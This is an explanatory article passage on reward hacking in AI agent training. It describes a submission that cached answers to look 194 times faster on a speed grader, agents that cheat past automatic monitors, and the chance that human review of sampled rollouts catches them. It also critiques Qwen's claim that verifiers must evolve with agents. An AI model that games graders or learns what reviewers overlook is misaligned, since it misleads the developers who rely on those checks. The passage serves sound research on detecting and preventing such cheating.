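Judging code by its behaviour worked well for Qwen's web pages, but running the code isn't always enough. Before releasing their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders. One grader measured how much faster an agent had made a piece of encryption software. A submission that stored its answers and returned them for repeated inputs appeared 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers then changed the inputs on every timed call. Behavioural checks therefore have to use conditions the agent can't prepare for, and even then they don't measure whether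 code is readable.

Developers can revise the reward to fix problems that nobody foresaw, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. But they have to notice the problem first, and by then training may have reinforced the behavior over many updates. A revision can also introduce new errors, so developers need to test each change on good work as well as on known exploits.

Human review can find problems that automatic monitors miss, and a useful sample can be small. If 2% of the rollouts that pass every automatic check are in fact cheating, a reviewer who reads 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer who recognizes only half of the cheating rollouts would need to read about 300 for the same chance of catching one. Human review works best when the verdicts don't feed directly into the reward, because the agent then has less opportunity to learn what reviewers overlook.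 It is still expensive for long rollouts, and it is better at finding common exploits than rare ones.

### Does any fixed reward last?

Qwen makes the stronger claim that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, so verifiers have to develop alongside them. An agent may learn to exploit a fixed reward, or it may improve until nearly every attempt gets the same score, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from.

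Qwen's experiments support part of this. Its unmonitored agent solved fewer tasks honestly late in training, and its static web-page judges became less useful as the model learned to write longer code. Cursor's experience was similar, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models.

But the experiments don't show that the verifier has to keep changing. Qwen compared its regularly updated behaviour monitor only with using no monitor, so the benefit could come from having a monitor rather than from updating it. The training run with the browser-based judge is some evidence against the claim, since code length stayed stable throughout. Qwen leaves developing its codebase evaluator alongside the agent to future work.

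Qwen also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a perfect universal verifier, even one that someone updates every week, but a verifier could still be accurate on the patches an agent actually writes.

A better test would train copies of the same agent with the same initial monitor, and update the monitor for only half of them. At several points in training, people who didn't know which monitor each copy had would read random samples of passing rollouts. If undetected cheating rose only under the frozen monitor, that would show the updates were useful for that agent. If it stayed low under both, a good fixed monitor would have been enough, at least up to the level of ability the agent reached.
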